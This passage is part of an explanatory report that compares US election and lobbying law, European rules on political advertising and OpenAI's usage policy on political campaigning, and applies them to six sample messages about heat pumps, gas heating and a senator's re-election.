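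The Commission had asked the Court to look beyond the text. The group had openly opposed Feingold's re-election and treated the judicial delays as a campaign issue. It planned to run its advertisements close to the election, during a Senate recess, and did not resume them afterwards. Roberts thought the group's motives were irrelevant and the timing proved little, since every advertisement covered by the 2002 rule airs shortly before an election. If courts asked what a speaker intended, he reasoned, every advertisement about a pending bill could lead to a trial about its sponsor's motives, and two groups could run the same words on the same day with only one committing a crime. He also rejected a test based on the advertisement's effect on voters, because speakers cannot control how listeners react.

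Election law differs here from the California Supreme Court's test in the Nike case. That test considered the speaker and the audience as well as the content, while Roberts wanted judges to look almost entirely at the words.

Three of the five justices in the majority thought his test was still too vague. Justice Antonin Scalia, who would have struck the ban down, argued that the Court had chosen the magic words in *Buckley* because broader tests were uncertain, and that any rule clear enough to protect every genuine issue ad would also protect many of the ads Congress had meant to stop.

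### Citizens United

The Court did that in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was seeking the 2008 Democratic nomination for president, and wanted to offer it on demand on cable television during the primaries. The majority applied Roberts's test and decided that the film could only be an appeal to vote against her. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government could not stop corporations from paying for such messages, or for express advocacy, so long as they acted independently of the candidate.

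Eight of the nine justices nevertheless kept the disclosure rules. The sponsor of an electioneering communication must still say in the advertisement who is responsible for it and file a report after spending more than $10,000 in a year. Citizens United argued that the disclosure rules should also be limited to express advocacy and its functional equivalent. The justices disagreed and applied the rules even to the short television advertisements for the film. They reasoned that even if those advertisements were purely commercial, the public has an interest in knowing who is talking about a candidate shortly before an election. Election law can therefore apply to commercial advertisements that mention a candidate.

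Most of these definitions now determine who must file reports and identify themselves, and seldom who may speak. Contributions are still limited, and an advertisement that an outside group coordinates with a candidate can count as a contribution. The Court has continued to remove spending limits, ruling on 30 June 2026 that Congress could not cap what parties spend in coordination with their candidates, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Week of June 29* (2026).

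### The Commission's rules and the internet

The Commission's own definition of express advocacy dates from 1995 and has two parts. Part (a) covers the magic words and campaign slogans such as "Nixon's the One", which in context can only reasonably mean a call to elect or defeat someone. Part (b) covers messages without such phrases if a reasonable person, taking the message as a whole, could only interpret it as advocating a candidate's election or defeat. It allows "limited reference to external events", such as how close the election is. Some federal courts initially refused to enforce part (b) because it went beyond *Buckley*, but the federal appeals court in Virginia upheld it in 2012, partly because Roberts's test was so similar.

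Federal election law regulates internet messages more lightly, especially when no one pays to distribute them. Many disclaimer and coordination rules apply to "public communications", which include broadcasts, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings and telephone banks. Internet messages count only if someone pays to place or promote them on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. If an unpaid individual posts, blogs or sends emails about a federal election, neither the work nor the use of computers and software counts as campaign spending, even if the person coordinates with the candidate. So federal election law mostly doesn't regulate a volunteer who drafts campaign emails with a chatbot at home, though OpenAI's restriction on campaign emails at scale would still apply.

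The number of similar copies also matters, because a mass mailing is more than 500 pieces of post with identical or "substantially similar" content within 30 days. Letters count as similar if they differ only in immaterial ways, such as the recipient's name, occupation or location. The Commission wrote that definition in 2002, when personalising a letter usually meant filling in a template. A language model can give each of 5,000 readers a different argument, and it is unclear whether those letters would count as substantially similar.

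### The Commission and AI in 2026

None of these definitions depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the message. The Commission has discussed AI mainly in connection with deception. In May 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to clarify that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deceptive AI campaign advertisements. Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023) reported that the commissioners deadlocked that June and that the group was trying again. Senators urged the commissioners to reconsider in a letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2023). In September 2024 the Commission declined to write a new rule and instead issued an interpretation that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

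In a July 2026 letter, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, urged the Federal Election Commission and three other federal bodies to work together against the risks AI posed to the midterm elections (Office of Representative Lawler, 2026). But the Commission needs four votes for most decisions, and by October only two of its six seats were filled, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026) reported that the Commission could not open investigations, impose fines, write rules or give candidates formal legal guidance. The regulations stayed in force, but a campaign unsure whether 5,000 AI-written letters made up a mass mailing could not get an official answer before the election.

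The *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that members of the U.S. House introduced in July, would require a statement in political advertisements that use AI-generated images, audio or video, but not in those that use AI only for text.

### What counts as lobbying

Federal law defines lobbying differently for different purposes. The most precise definition is in tax law and applies to charities. A charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying is a substantial part of its work, but "substantial" is hard to measure. According to a Treasury explanation in Tax Notes, Congress had concerns about that test and in 1976 offered many charities fixed dollar limits as an alternative. A charity that chooses the limits pays a 25% tax on lobbying spending above them.

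These limits made an exact definition necessary. Direct lobbying, in the outline that Mattison, in *Lobbying Basics*, gives, is a communication to a legislator or legislative staff that reflects a view on specific legislation. Grass roots lobbying means trying to influence legislation through the public. Under the regulation, which eCFR also carries, a message to the public counts only if it does all of the following:

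1. It refers to specific legislation.
2. It reflects a view on that legislation.
3. It encourages the recipient to take action on it.

Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501h Election* (2021) explains that "specific legislation" includes taxes, budgets, the confirmation of judges, and proposals that nobody has yet introduced or written down. The term excludes regulations, executive orders, lawsuits and the enforcement of existing laws, so a charity can ask the public to write to an environmental agency about a new rule without using any of its lobbying allowance.

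The call to action is also defined narrowly. A message contains one if it tells people to contact a legislator, gives a legislator's contact details, or supplies a petition or similar material to send. It also contains one if it identifies a legislator who will vote on the bill as opposing it, as undecided, as the reader's representative, or as a member of the committee considering it. A leaflet that harshly condemns a bill but does none of these things is not grass roots lobbying.

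A message can count as lobbying without a call to action in two cases. When the public votes on a ballot measure, the voters are the legislators, so a message to them that takes a side on the measure is direct lobbying. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Special Rule for Paid Mass Media Advertisements* discusses the other case, highly publicised legislation. If a charity runs a paid mass media advertisement in the two weeks before a vote, and the advertisement takes a view on the subject and mentions the bill, the tax authorities presume that it is lobbying.

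Businesses can deduct ordinary advertising from their taxable income, but they can't deduct what they spend on influencing legislation, including attempts to sway public opinion about it. Their accountants therefore have to separate commercial from political messages for tax purposes, whether or not a court would.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 is instead meant to show the public who is paid to approach officials. It requires professional lobbyists, or the organisations that employ them, to register and report once their work passes certain thresholds of time and money. It covers contacts with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials, including contacts about regulations and executive orders, which the charity rule leaves out. But it exempts material distributed to the public, so a company can spend millions urging voters to call their senators without making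 a lobbying contact under the Act.

### Explicit tests and tests of purpose

An explicit test is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. Anyone can compare a draft with footnote 52, and people will usually agree on the result. But a sponsor can delete the words "vote against" and keep the rest of the attack. The charity rule has the same weakness, because a charity can usually drop its request to call a senator and keep the rest of its message.

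Tests of purpose catch disguised campaign messages, but they leave honest speakers unsure what is allowed. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses such a test to enforce a separate rule that bars charities from taking any part in campaigns for or against candidates. In a 2007 ruling, it listed factors that include whether a message names a candidate, criticises the candidate's position, appears close to an election, or coincides with something other than the election, such as a vote on a bill. No factor decides the matter alone. A small charity without a lawyer to interpret these factors may stay quiet.

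The court records contain examples of both problems. The $25 million that the two brothers spent as Republicans for Clean Air shows how much spending an explicit test can miss. Congress had written its rule to be clear, but the rule still covered too much and took "Wedding" off the air. Roberts's test is a compromise because it considers only an advertisement's text but reads that text as a whole. It resolves doubtful cases in the speaker's favor and probably permits most of the advertisements that worried Congress in 2002.

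The Supreme Court has dealt with the trade-off partly by applying stricter tests to harsher rules. It allowed bans only on messages that were unmistakably about voting, and later struck down those bans altogether, but it accepts a much broader definition when the sponsor only has to file a report. AI developers who followed the same reasoning would use narrow, explicit definitions for the messages their models refuse to write, and broader ones for lighter measures such as labels.

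### The six messages

The heat-pump maker's "Order today" in Message 1 falls outside election and lobbying law, and the maker can deduct the message's cost as advertising. The gas utility's claim to have the safest pipes in Message 3 also falls outside both, because it mentions no candidate, law or official.

Message 2, "Tell your senator to keep the heat-pump tax credit", is the clearest example of lobbying the public. If Congress is considering a repeal, the message refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and tells people to contact a legislator, so a charity would have to count it as grass roots lobbying. The maker is a company, so that rule doesn't apply, but the company cannot deduct the cost of the message. It would not have to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act for this message alone, because the message goes to the public. If one of its employees wrote to the senator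 directly, that could be a lobbying contact.

Election law might still reach Message 2, even though it isn't express advocacy and resembles "Wedding" closely enough to pass the Wisconsin Right to Life test. It could be an electioneering communication if the maker aired it on television shortly before an election in which one of the state's senators was running. The regulation treats "your Congressman" as a clear reference to a candidate, but "your senator" is less clear because each state has two.

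Message 4, the health charity's "Gas heating makes children ill", is issue advocacy, and none of these rules apply to it. That holds even in a town about to vote on banning gas in new homes, because the message doesn't mention the ballot measure. If the charity added "so support the ban", the message would become direct lobbying under the tax rules, which don't require a call to action for this kind of lobbying.

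Almost every test classifies Message 5 differently. Five weeks before an election in which Senator Marsh is a candidate, the charity says that she voted to keep gas heating and asks people to call her and ask why. The message contains no magic words, so it is not express advocacy under *Buckley*. Part (b) of the Commission's definition probably doesn't cover it either, because reasonable people could disagree about whether it encourages a vote or a phone call.

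Message 5 would be an electioneering communication if the charity aired it on television 35 days before a general election, which is within the 60-day window, and at least 50,000 people in the state could receive it. It would not be one 35 days before a primary, when the window is 30 days, or if the charity sent it by email or post. Since *Citizens United*, the charity could run the message either way, but it might have to report what it spent on television.

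Under Roberts's test, Message 5 is a closer call than "Wedding" because it criticises a past vote and names no pending bill, which makes the phone call look more like a pretext. It would probably still pass, because a constituent might reasonably want an explanation. Lobbying law is less of a problem for the charity, since a message about a past vote refers to no specific legislation and so is probably not grass roots lobbying. The biggest risk would be that the IRS could revoke the charity's tax exemption, because the message names a candidate, criticises her record and appears near an election with no Senate vote to explain the timing.

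"Vote Marsh out" in Message 6 is express advocacy under every version of the test. The campaign may spend as much as it wants on sending the message, but must report the cost. Political committees must also say who paid for an email if they send more than 500 substantially similar copies, so whether this rule applies may depend on how much the 5,000 versions differ. A volunteer who sent the same emails would not have to report anything.

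## How does European law define political advertising?

European law counts many messages as political that US law treats as ordinary issue debate, and it has heavily restricted some of them. The strictest US rules applied to express advocacy, which tells people how to vote. In Europe, a television ad against factory farming counted as political even though it mentioned no election, party or law.

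The European Court of Human Rights made that ruling. It hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression in Article 10 and binds 46 countries, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The European Union is a separate organisation of 27 countries, and it adopted its own definition of political advertising in 2024.

### The pig-farming film

In the early 1990s, the Swiss meat industry advertised on television, and the animal protection association Verein gegen Tierfabriken (VgT, roughly "association against animal factories") made a 55-second film in reply. The European Court of Human Rights described the film in *VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland* (2001). It opens with a sow building a shelter for her piglets in a forest, to soft music. It then shows pigs in a noisy hall gnawing at iron bars while a voice compares the conditions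 to concentration camps. It ends by asking viewers to eat less meat, for their own good and that of animals and nature.

The company that sold advertising time on Swiss national television refused the film in January 1994 because of its "clear political character". Swiss law banned religious and political advertising on radio and television, along with advertising for alcohol, tobacco and medicines. The government wanted the ban on political advertising to stop rich groups from buying a political advantage. Switzerland's Federal Court added that the ban protected broadcasters' independence and left newspapers a source of income.

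VgT argued that its film was information, not politics. The Strasbourg judges considered it political because it did not encourage anyone to buy a product and expressed controversial opinions about modern society. But this classification helped VgT, since the Convention leaves governments less room to restrict public debate than commercial speech. The judges ruled unanimously that Switzerland had violated Article 10. They did not think a ban that covered only some media could be particularly pressing. Nobody had suggested that VgT was a powerful financial group, and it had no other way to reach the whole country on television.

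VgT lost its complaint that Switzerland had discriminated against it by letting the meat industry advertise. The judges accepted that the industry's commercials aimed to increase sales while VgT's film was about animal protection, so the two were not comparable. This made "buy meat" commercial and "eat less meat" political, although both try to change what the same viewers buy. A company that is happy with the current market can advertise without mentioning a public question, but people who object to its product usually can't. A ban on political advertising alone will therefore tend to silence the objectors, whatever its drafters intended.

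The Swiss government also argued that the company that refused the advertisement was private and free to choose its customers. The judges held the state responsible because both the company and the Federal Court had relied on the statutory ban. They declined to set out a general theory of how far the Convention applies between private parties, so the ruling is of little help to someone whose advertisement a platform rejects under its own policy.

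VgT then tried again to get the film on air and failed. According to HRLC's case note *Freedom of Expression and the Restrictions on Advertising*, the Strasbourg court found that Switzerland's failure to carry out the first judgment was a new breach.

### The British broadcasting ban

The United Kingdom has a similar ban in section 321 of the Communications Act 2003. It bars three kinds of advertisement from television and radio, which the blog post *Judge Bratza cites 'gay marriage' to justify the prohibition on 'political' advertising* (2013) reproduces:

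- advertisements by or for a body whose aims are "wholly or mainly of a political nature"
- advertisements "directed towards a political end"
- advertisements connected with an industrial dispute

The Act defines political ends broadly. They include influencing elections, changing the law and influencing government decisions, in Britain or abroad. They also include influencing public opinion on any matter of public controversy in the United Kingdom, which covers most of what US lawyers call issue advocacy.

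The rule about political bodies depends only on who the advertiser is. According to the case summary *Animal Defenders International v The United Kingdom*, it applies whatever the advertisement contains, so a campaign group could not buy a radio spot even to advertise a jumble sale.

Animal Defenders International, a group that campaigns against the use of animals in entertainment and research, challenged the ban. Its television advertisement showed a girl playing a primate in a cage while a voice described how people mistreat primates. Ó Fathaigh (2013) writes that it was no surprise when the Broadcast Advertising Clearance Centre, which vetted commercials, found that the advertisement breached the Act. The British courts upheld the ban, and in April 2013 the Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's largest panel, also upheld it by nine votes to eight.

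King (2013), in *Deference, Dialogue and Animal Defenders International*, identifies the main issue as whether a blanket ban was proportionate or whether groups like Animal Defenders International should have had an exception. The majority accepted the ban, reasoning that if regulators had to assess each advertiser, wealthy interests could set up advocacy groups as fronts, and every refusal could lead to a dispute about which groups were genuine. In the United States, a group called Republicans for Clean Air turned out to be two brothers, which supports the worry about fronts.

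The majority also gave considerable weight to how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban, according to Sussex Media Law's *ECtHR Dismisses Animal Defenders “Political Advertising” Art.10 application* (2013). European countries had no common approach to such advertising, and the ban left campaigners free to use newspapers, posters and the internet. The judges considered television and radio more influential than online media, a view that would be harder to defend today.

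Five of the eight dissenters compared the case with VgT's in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Ziemele, Sajó, Kalaydjieva, Vučinić and De Gaetano* (2013). They called the two bans "essentially identical". It seemed to follow, they wrote, that such a ban was unnecessary in Swiss democracy but proportionate in Britain.

The dissenters were right that the rulings are hard to reconcile. Both groups were small and objected to the treatment of animals, and neither had tried to buy an election. The majority's best argument is that a ban without exceptions is easier to administer than one that requires officials to judge the worth of each campaign. But such a ban burdens small charities, and the definition of a political end is vague enough that someone still has to decide what counts as controversial.

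### The EU's two tests

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, often called the TTPA, requires publishers to label political advertisements and restricts the use of personal data to target them. It does not ban the advertisements. Most of it has applied since 10 October 2025, and it covers newspapers, billboards, broadcasts and websites.

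A message is political advertising if it meets either of these tests:

1. **Identity.** The message comes from a political actor, or from someone acting for one, and is not purely private or purely commercial.
2. **Influence.** The message is "liable and designed to influence" an election or referendum, voting behaviour, or a legislative or regulatory process, at any level from the EU to a town council. Anyone can be the sponsor.

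Political actors include parties, candidates, elected officials, members of governments and organisations that exist solely to influence a vote, as well as people who represent them and promote their political aims. Their purely commercial messages are exempt, so a mayor's advertisement for bread from a bakery the mayor owns would probably not count as political advertising.

The commercial exception applies only to the identity test. A company's message that meets the influence test is political advertising even if the company's motive is profit. According to the Regulation's preamble, companies advertise their good works to improve their brands, but commercial advertising falls within the rules when it is liable and designed to influence a vote or a law. An energy company could therefore praise its own wind farms without a political label, but would need one if it asked voters to support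 a wind farm in a referendum.

The phrase "liable and designed" combines a likely effect with a purpose. There must be a "clear and substantial link" between the message and its potential to influence the outcome, and the purpose must be evident when the message runs, not inferred later from its results. Anyone classifying a message must consider all its features, including its content, sponsor, language, context, timing, means of distribution, target audience and objective.

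Chief Justice Roberts took nearly the opposite approach to the European one in the Wisconsin Right to Life case, where he rejected tests based on motive and timing. The European test is much better at catching disguised campaign advertisements. However, it makes it harder for a small charity to know whether its leaflet counts as political advertising, although the consequence is usually a label rather than a ban.

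EU law also defines lawmaking more broadly than US charity law, which leaves out regulations. The EU definition includes any binding decision of general application, so a message urging people to oppose a new environmental regulation can be political advertising.

The definition excludes official information about how to vote, free slots that the law gives to candidates, journalism under editorial control, and opinions that people express in a personal capacity. The last exclusion does not apply when someone is paid, for example when an influencer accepts a free trip to Brussels in return for posts about a pending law.

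### Guidance on doubtful cases

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its guidelines on 8 October 2025, two days before the rules took effect (Agence Europe, *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*). The guidelines are not binding.

Simon, writing for the civil liberties group Liberties before the guidelines appeared, warned that the vague definition of political advertising could cover advocacy campaigns and civic discussion. EASA (2026), which represents advertising self-regulators, raised similar concerns about the draft guidance. It wanted the Commission to interpret the listed features more neutrally and stressed that a message needs a clear and substantial link to a vote or a law.

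Whether someone pays for a message matters as much as its subject. The European Partnership for Democracy's *TTPA Cheatsheet* (2026), written for civil society groups, gives the example of an NGO that pays an agency to prepare a billboard advertisement and so has to supply the information for the label. If the NGO posts a similar message on its own social media account without paying to promote it, only the rules on targeting can apply.

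The Regulation covers the paid preparation of advertisements as well as their publication, so a copywriter can have duties under it. It exempts ancillary services, such as printing and computer services, that have no direct influence on an advertisement's content. A chatbot subscription doesn't fit neatly into either category. The developer, like some printers, doesn't know about the campaign, but its model may write every word of the advertisement.

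### Labels and personal data

A publisher must label a political advertisement as such, name its sponsor and whoever controls the sponsor, and identify any election or law the advertisement concerns. A transparency notice must also state the amount paid, whether the money was public or private, whether it came from inside the EU, and any targeting. For example, Social Europe's *Transparency Notice* reports that the Socialists and Democrats group in the European Parliament paid €14,800 of public money for eight months of untargeted advertisements on Social Europe's website and in its newsletters.

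Sponsors must declare whether their advertisements are political. An advertising service must ask for a correction if a declaration is obviously wrong, but it doesn't have to investigate every customer. The publisher must withhold an advertisement if it can't fill in missing information. National authorities can impose fines of up to 6% of a company's annual turnover.

In the three months before a vote, only EU citizens, permanent residents entitled to vote in it, and EU-based organisations free of foreign control may sponsor advertisements about it.

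The rules on personal data are stricter. An online political advertiser may use personal data to choose its audience only under these conditions:

- It collected the data directly from the person.
- The person gave explicit consent to the use of the data for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- It does not profile people with sensitive data, such as their political opinions, religion or health.

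Advertisers may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. Parties and non-profit bodies are exempt from these conditions when they write to their members, former members and subscribers, unless they use the data to select recipients further or to vary the messages.

The EU applies general data protection rules to everyone and adds stricter ones when the purpose is political. It treats tailored political messages as more dangerous than tailored selling because such messages may distort elections and expose people's beliefs. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, struck down a limit on targeted selling in the Vermont prescription case.

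### Why Google and Meta left

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU. It said that the definition could cover an extremely wide range of issues that it could not reliably identify at scale, and that it lacked dependable data on local elections. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty for its own ban, which took effect on 6 October 2025. It also complained that the rules would restrict how advertisers reach audiences, and said it had run its own transparency tools for political advertisements since 2018. Candidates and other users can still post about politics without paying.

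Critics disagree about whether the companies had to leave. In a German commentary, *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), the journalist Ingo Dachwitz argued that they made a calculated choice to ban political ads rather than comply. Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising, put more of the blame on the law. Its *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the platforms would probably have stayed if the EU had required only transparency and checks on advertisers.

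Social Europe's notice shows that a publisher with one political client can comply, but it is weak evidence that a company that has to sort millions of advertisements in 27 countries can do the same. Meta already labelled political advertisements, so labelling was probably only part of its problem. The consent rules also affect the targeting that makes its advertising valuable.

EU law required platforms to label political advertisements. Whatever its motive, Meta went further and stopped accepting them, along with advertisements on social issues that might not have met the legal definition.

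### What happened after the withdrawal

The bans did not remove all political advertising. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) found that candidates' advertisements, proxy pages and AI-generated campaigns continued on Meta between late October 2025 and 20 February 2026, before Hungary's April election. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), written with Hungarian researchers, reported systemic failures by social media platforms during the election. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found that politicians were also still advertising on Meta in Ireland, where the company rejected advertisements once someone had pointed them out.

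Official campaigns did lose access in Germany. Parties and other political actors spent around €14 million on online advertising in the three months before the country's February 2025 federal election, according to Who Targets Me. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of the spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent about ten times as much, and the two largest centrist parties, the CDU and SPD, each spent about five times as much. Before the 2026 election in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, spending and paid reach were effectively zero for every party. A few hundred advertisements that mentioned parties still ran, but few came from official campaigns.

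Who Targets Me concluded that the loss of advertising probably helped shape the result but did not decide it. The spending figures show which parties lost a tool they had used, but not how many votes it would have won them. In *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, a news report on the campaigns in eastern Germany, Dachwitz (2026) found that the campaigns seemed more varied without the advertisements. But he also reported that social media algorithms, which reward populism, had become more important. Google's and Meta's bans do not apply to unpaid posts, so parties whose unpaid posts already do well lose the least.

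In April 2026, the Commission set technical standards for the public database of online political advertisements that the law provides for, and on 12 October it launched a pilot version, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. On 4 November, Commissioner Michael McGrath met interested groups to review early experience with the law and discuss how to make it clearer and easier to comply with, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026). The database will not include advertisements from two of the largest platforms.

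### The six messages

On British television and radio, only the heat-pump maker's "Order today" in Message 1 would clearly be acceptable. The maker's appeal about the tax credit (Message 2) is meant to influence the law, and Messages 5 and 6 concern a politician facing election. The charity's "Gas heating makes children ill" (Message 4) would probably be unacceptable because it is meant to influence opinion on a public controversy. The gas utility's claim to have the safest pipes (Message 3) might also be unacceptable if the press criticism had made their safety controversial.

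Assuming the messages run in a member state with a senate, the EU rules give different results. Message 1 is ordinary advertising, and would be even if a senator owned the company.

Message 2 is political advertising because the maker is trying to influence a law, regardless of its financial interest in the tax credit. If the maker pays a newspaper to print the appeal, the newspaper must label it, whereas Meta and Google would refuse to run it.

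Message 3 is probably commercial, because the utility is defending its reputation and mentions no vote or law. That could change if it ran the message heavily while parliament was considering a bill on pipe safety, since timing and objective both count.

Whether Message 4 counts as political advertising depends even more on context. As a general health warning, it has no clear link to a vote. If the charity paid to show it in a town about to vote on banning gas in new homes, it would probably count. Meta's ban could stop it in either case, because Meta treats health as a social issue.

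Message 5 is very likely political. The charity criticises Senator Marsh's voting record five weeks before her election, and asking people to call her does not remove the link to the election. The message's medium, television or online, doesn't matter here, although it would under the US rule on electioneering communications. The charity could publish the message with a label if it were based in the EU and free of foreign control. It could also post the message on its own website without a label if the post were unpaid and untargeted.

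Message 6, "Vote Marsh out", meets the identity test because it comes from a campaign, and it also meets the influence test. The campaign may send the same wording to anyone on its subscriber list, but the exemption for subscribers does not cover using their data to tailor the message. To send 5,000 individually tailored versions, the campaign would need each reader's explicit consent, and it could not profile readers by political opinion even if they agreed. A kettle company could send 5,000 tailored emails without meeting these conditions, though it would still have to follow the EU's general privacy rules.

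## What does OpenAI count as political campaigning?

OpenAI counts a message as political campaigning only if someone produces or distributes it at scale and it favours or opposes a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. This is narrower than the EU's definition of political advertising, but OpenAI forbids using its services for campaigning altogether, whereas the EU usually asks for a label. OpenAI also forbids lobbying but does not define it.

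### The policy and the help page

The current version of OpenAI's usage policy, which took effect on 20 November 2026, deals with politics in one line. It bans using the company's services for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". The line appears in a list of ways to manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or interfere with their rights, just below fraud, spam and impersonation. Election interference plainly belongs in that list, but campaigning and lobbying are lawful, and OpenAI does not explain why it groups them with fraud.

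The policy defines none of the four terms. Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI (2024) gave as examples misstating who may vote or when, and claiming that a vote is meaningless. The November revision concerned other matters, such as using OpenAI's models to train rival models, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

In the policy, the words "political campaigning" link to the help page on campaigning restrictions. There, OpenAI restricts "scaled campaign messaging", which can be text, sound or images. The advocacy may be "direct or implied".

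Campaigns may use OpenAI's models for staff memos, event plans, budgets, legal compliance and summaries of polls for internal use. They may also get help with speeches, scripts and slogans if a person delivers them. They may not use the models to create or automatically send campaign emails, texts, robocalls or social media posts, or to decide which voter or donor should get which message. They also may not run chatbots that talk to the public, or connect campaign text to outside software that distributes it.

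So how a message reaches people matters as much as its wording. A volunteer can ask ChatGPT for a script that criticises a senator and read it over the phone to 200 voters, but having ChatGPT turn the script into 200 text messages breaks the rule.

OpenAI's policy links the term to the help page, so the page's narrower definition applies. Read alone, the policy would seem to bar ChatGPT from helping with a campaign speech at all. In other places the policy is stricter than the page and has to prevail. For instance, the page permits data analysis, but the policy forbids classifying individuals by their personal traits or social behaviour, or inferring sensitive facts about them. A campaign that asked a model to guess which people on its mailing list were religious would therefore break the policy, as a note at the end of the page warns.

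The ban on classifying people also applies to retailers. Taken literally, it would stop them from sorting customers by personal traits to send each group a different offer, which is close to what OpenAI's marketing guide recommends.

### Is one campaign email "scaled"?

OpenAI sets no numerical threshold like the 500 copies in the US disclaimer rule for political committees' emails. Its examples of prohibited uses include "campaign emails" without mentioning scale, so a single email seems to match an example even though it falls outside the definition. The examples presumably illustrate the definition, in which case one email to a neighbour would not be prohibited. OpenAI's statement on the 2026 elections supports this reading, since it lets campaigns use the models for "everyday writing".

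A single email that a model writes and a campaign sends to 50,000 subscribers with its own software is harder to classify. Whether it is scaled messaging depends on whether OpenAI measures scale by the number of versions or the number of recipients.

When OpenAI first limited its ban to scaled uses, in 2023, the test seemed to be how many different versions of a message a campaign produced. Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy there, told the Washington Post that a candidate could use ChatGPT to revise a stump speech but not to write 100,000 different messages for 100,000 voters (*AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads*, 2023). The number of readers now seems to matter as well, because the current list of prohibited uses includes robocalls and push notifications, which usually carry the same words to everyone. But audience size can't be the whole test, because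 OpenAI allows a televised speech, which reaches far more people than most emails. The rule makes most sense as a limit on campaign messages sent in bulk without a person delivering them, and on that reading the email to 50,000 subscribers breaks it.

A user of OpenAI's developer forum raised a related problem in *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*. Fundraising firms write most political fundraising emails in the United States, each on behalf of dozens of campaigns. The user asked whether these firms could use the models or only the campaigns could, since each campaign sends less. OpenAI's current help page answers part of this question. Its restrictions apply to every user, and campaigns must consider whether they are building a "workflow" that creates scaled messaging or automates its distribution. A fundraising firm runs such a workflow almost by definition.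 Making 5,000 separate requests for one email each would also count, though OpenAI would have to notice that the requests were connected. The test is much less useful to a volunteer who writes a weekly email to 40 supporters of a school board candidate.

### When does a message imply advocacy?

OpenAI's phrase "direct or implied" covers messages that fall outside both the explicit-words test in *Buckley* and Chief Justice Roberts's later test. Roberts's test covers only messages that nobody could reasonably read as anything but an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. OpenAI doesn't explain whether timing matters, or whether an implied message is judged by the writer's intent or the reader's understanding.

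Suppose a charity emails 20,000 members a table of how each candidate voted on heating bills. The table contains no opinion, but the members know that the charity has opposed gas heating for years, and many will take "voted to keep gas" as a reason to vote for someone else. The tax reform group won its case over a similar bulletin in 1980, but the charity's email could still count as political campaigning under OpenAI's definition.

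The definition also has no exception for journalism, unlike the EU's. If a local newspaper drafted its endorsement for mayor with ChatGPT and emailed it to every subscriber, the email would count as scaled messaging for a candidate, though OpenAI probably didn't have newspapers in mind.

OpenAI uses a broad definition of advocacy in a ban, whereas US courts accepted broad definitions only for disclosure rules. Because the ban applies only to advocacy at scale, it leaves out most private users, who rarely send anything in bulk. The scale requirement gives little protection to charities, unions and newspapers, which communicate with their members and readers mainly by mass email.

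The definition doesn't cover arguments about public questions that don't involve a candidate, party or ballot measure. A union can have ChatGPT write emails to 50,000 members arguing that the minimum wage is too low. If the emails also ask members to write to Congress, they may be lobbying.

### Lobbying without a definition

The help page's subtitle promises to explain which lobbying activities OpenAI prohibits. That subtitle is missing from an earlier version that OpenAI had published by June 2026, but the text below it is essentially the same in both. It defines campaigning and mentions lobbying only to remind users that the policy restricts it. The policy's bare word is therefore all there is to apply, and it can mean at least three things:

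- paid professionals contacting officials, which is roughly what the federal lobbying register covers
- urging the public to press legislators about a law, which US tax law also treats as lobbying
- any attempt to influence a law, including a citizen's letter to a senator

OpenAI's treatment of one company in 2023 gives some idea of what it counted as political campaigning then. FiscalNote, a Washington firm that sells data to lobbyists and advocacy groups, had announced that it would use ChatGPT to raise productivity in the lobbying industry. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reports that OpenAI told the firm it could not advertise the model for politics. FiscalNote removed those lines from its announcement and added an editor's note that ChatGPT could be used solely for "grassroots advocacy campaigns". Part of the trouble was VoterVoice, a product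 that interest groups use to send officials hundreds of millions of targeted messages about legislation. OpenAI did not object to SmartCheck, another FiscalNote product, which used ChatGPT to advise grassroots groups on the subject lines and links in their email campaigns.

At that time the rules made an exception for grassroots advocacy, as Engadget also noted, but the current policy does not. Malfacini described the 2023 rule as a ban on scaled uses for campaigns "or lobbying", so OpenAI may still intend to restrict both only at scale, but it has published a scale threshold only for campaigning. As written, its rules are stricter about one letter to a legislator than about one speech for a candidate. It seems unlikely that OpenAI wants to stop people from writing to their representatives, and it could clarify this with a sentence on its help page.

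### From a flat ban to the present rule

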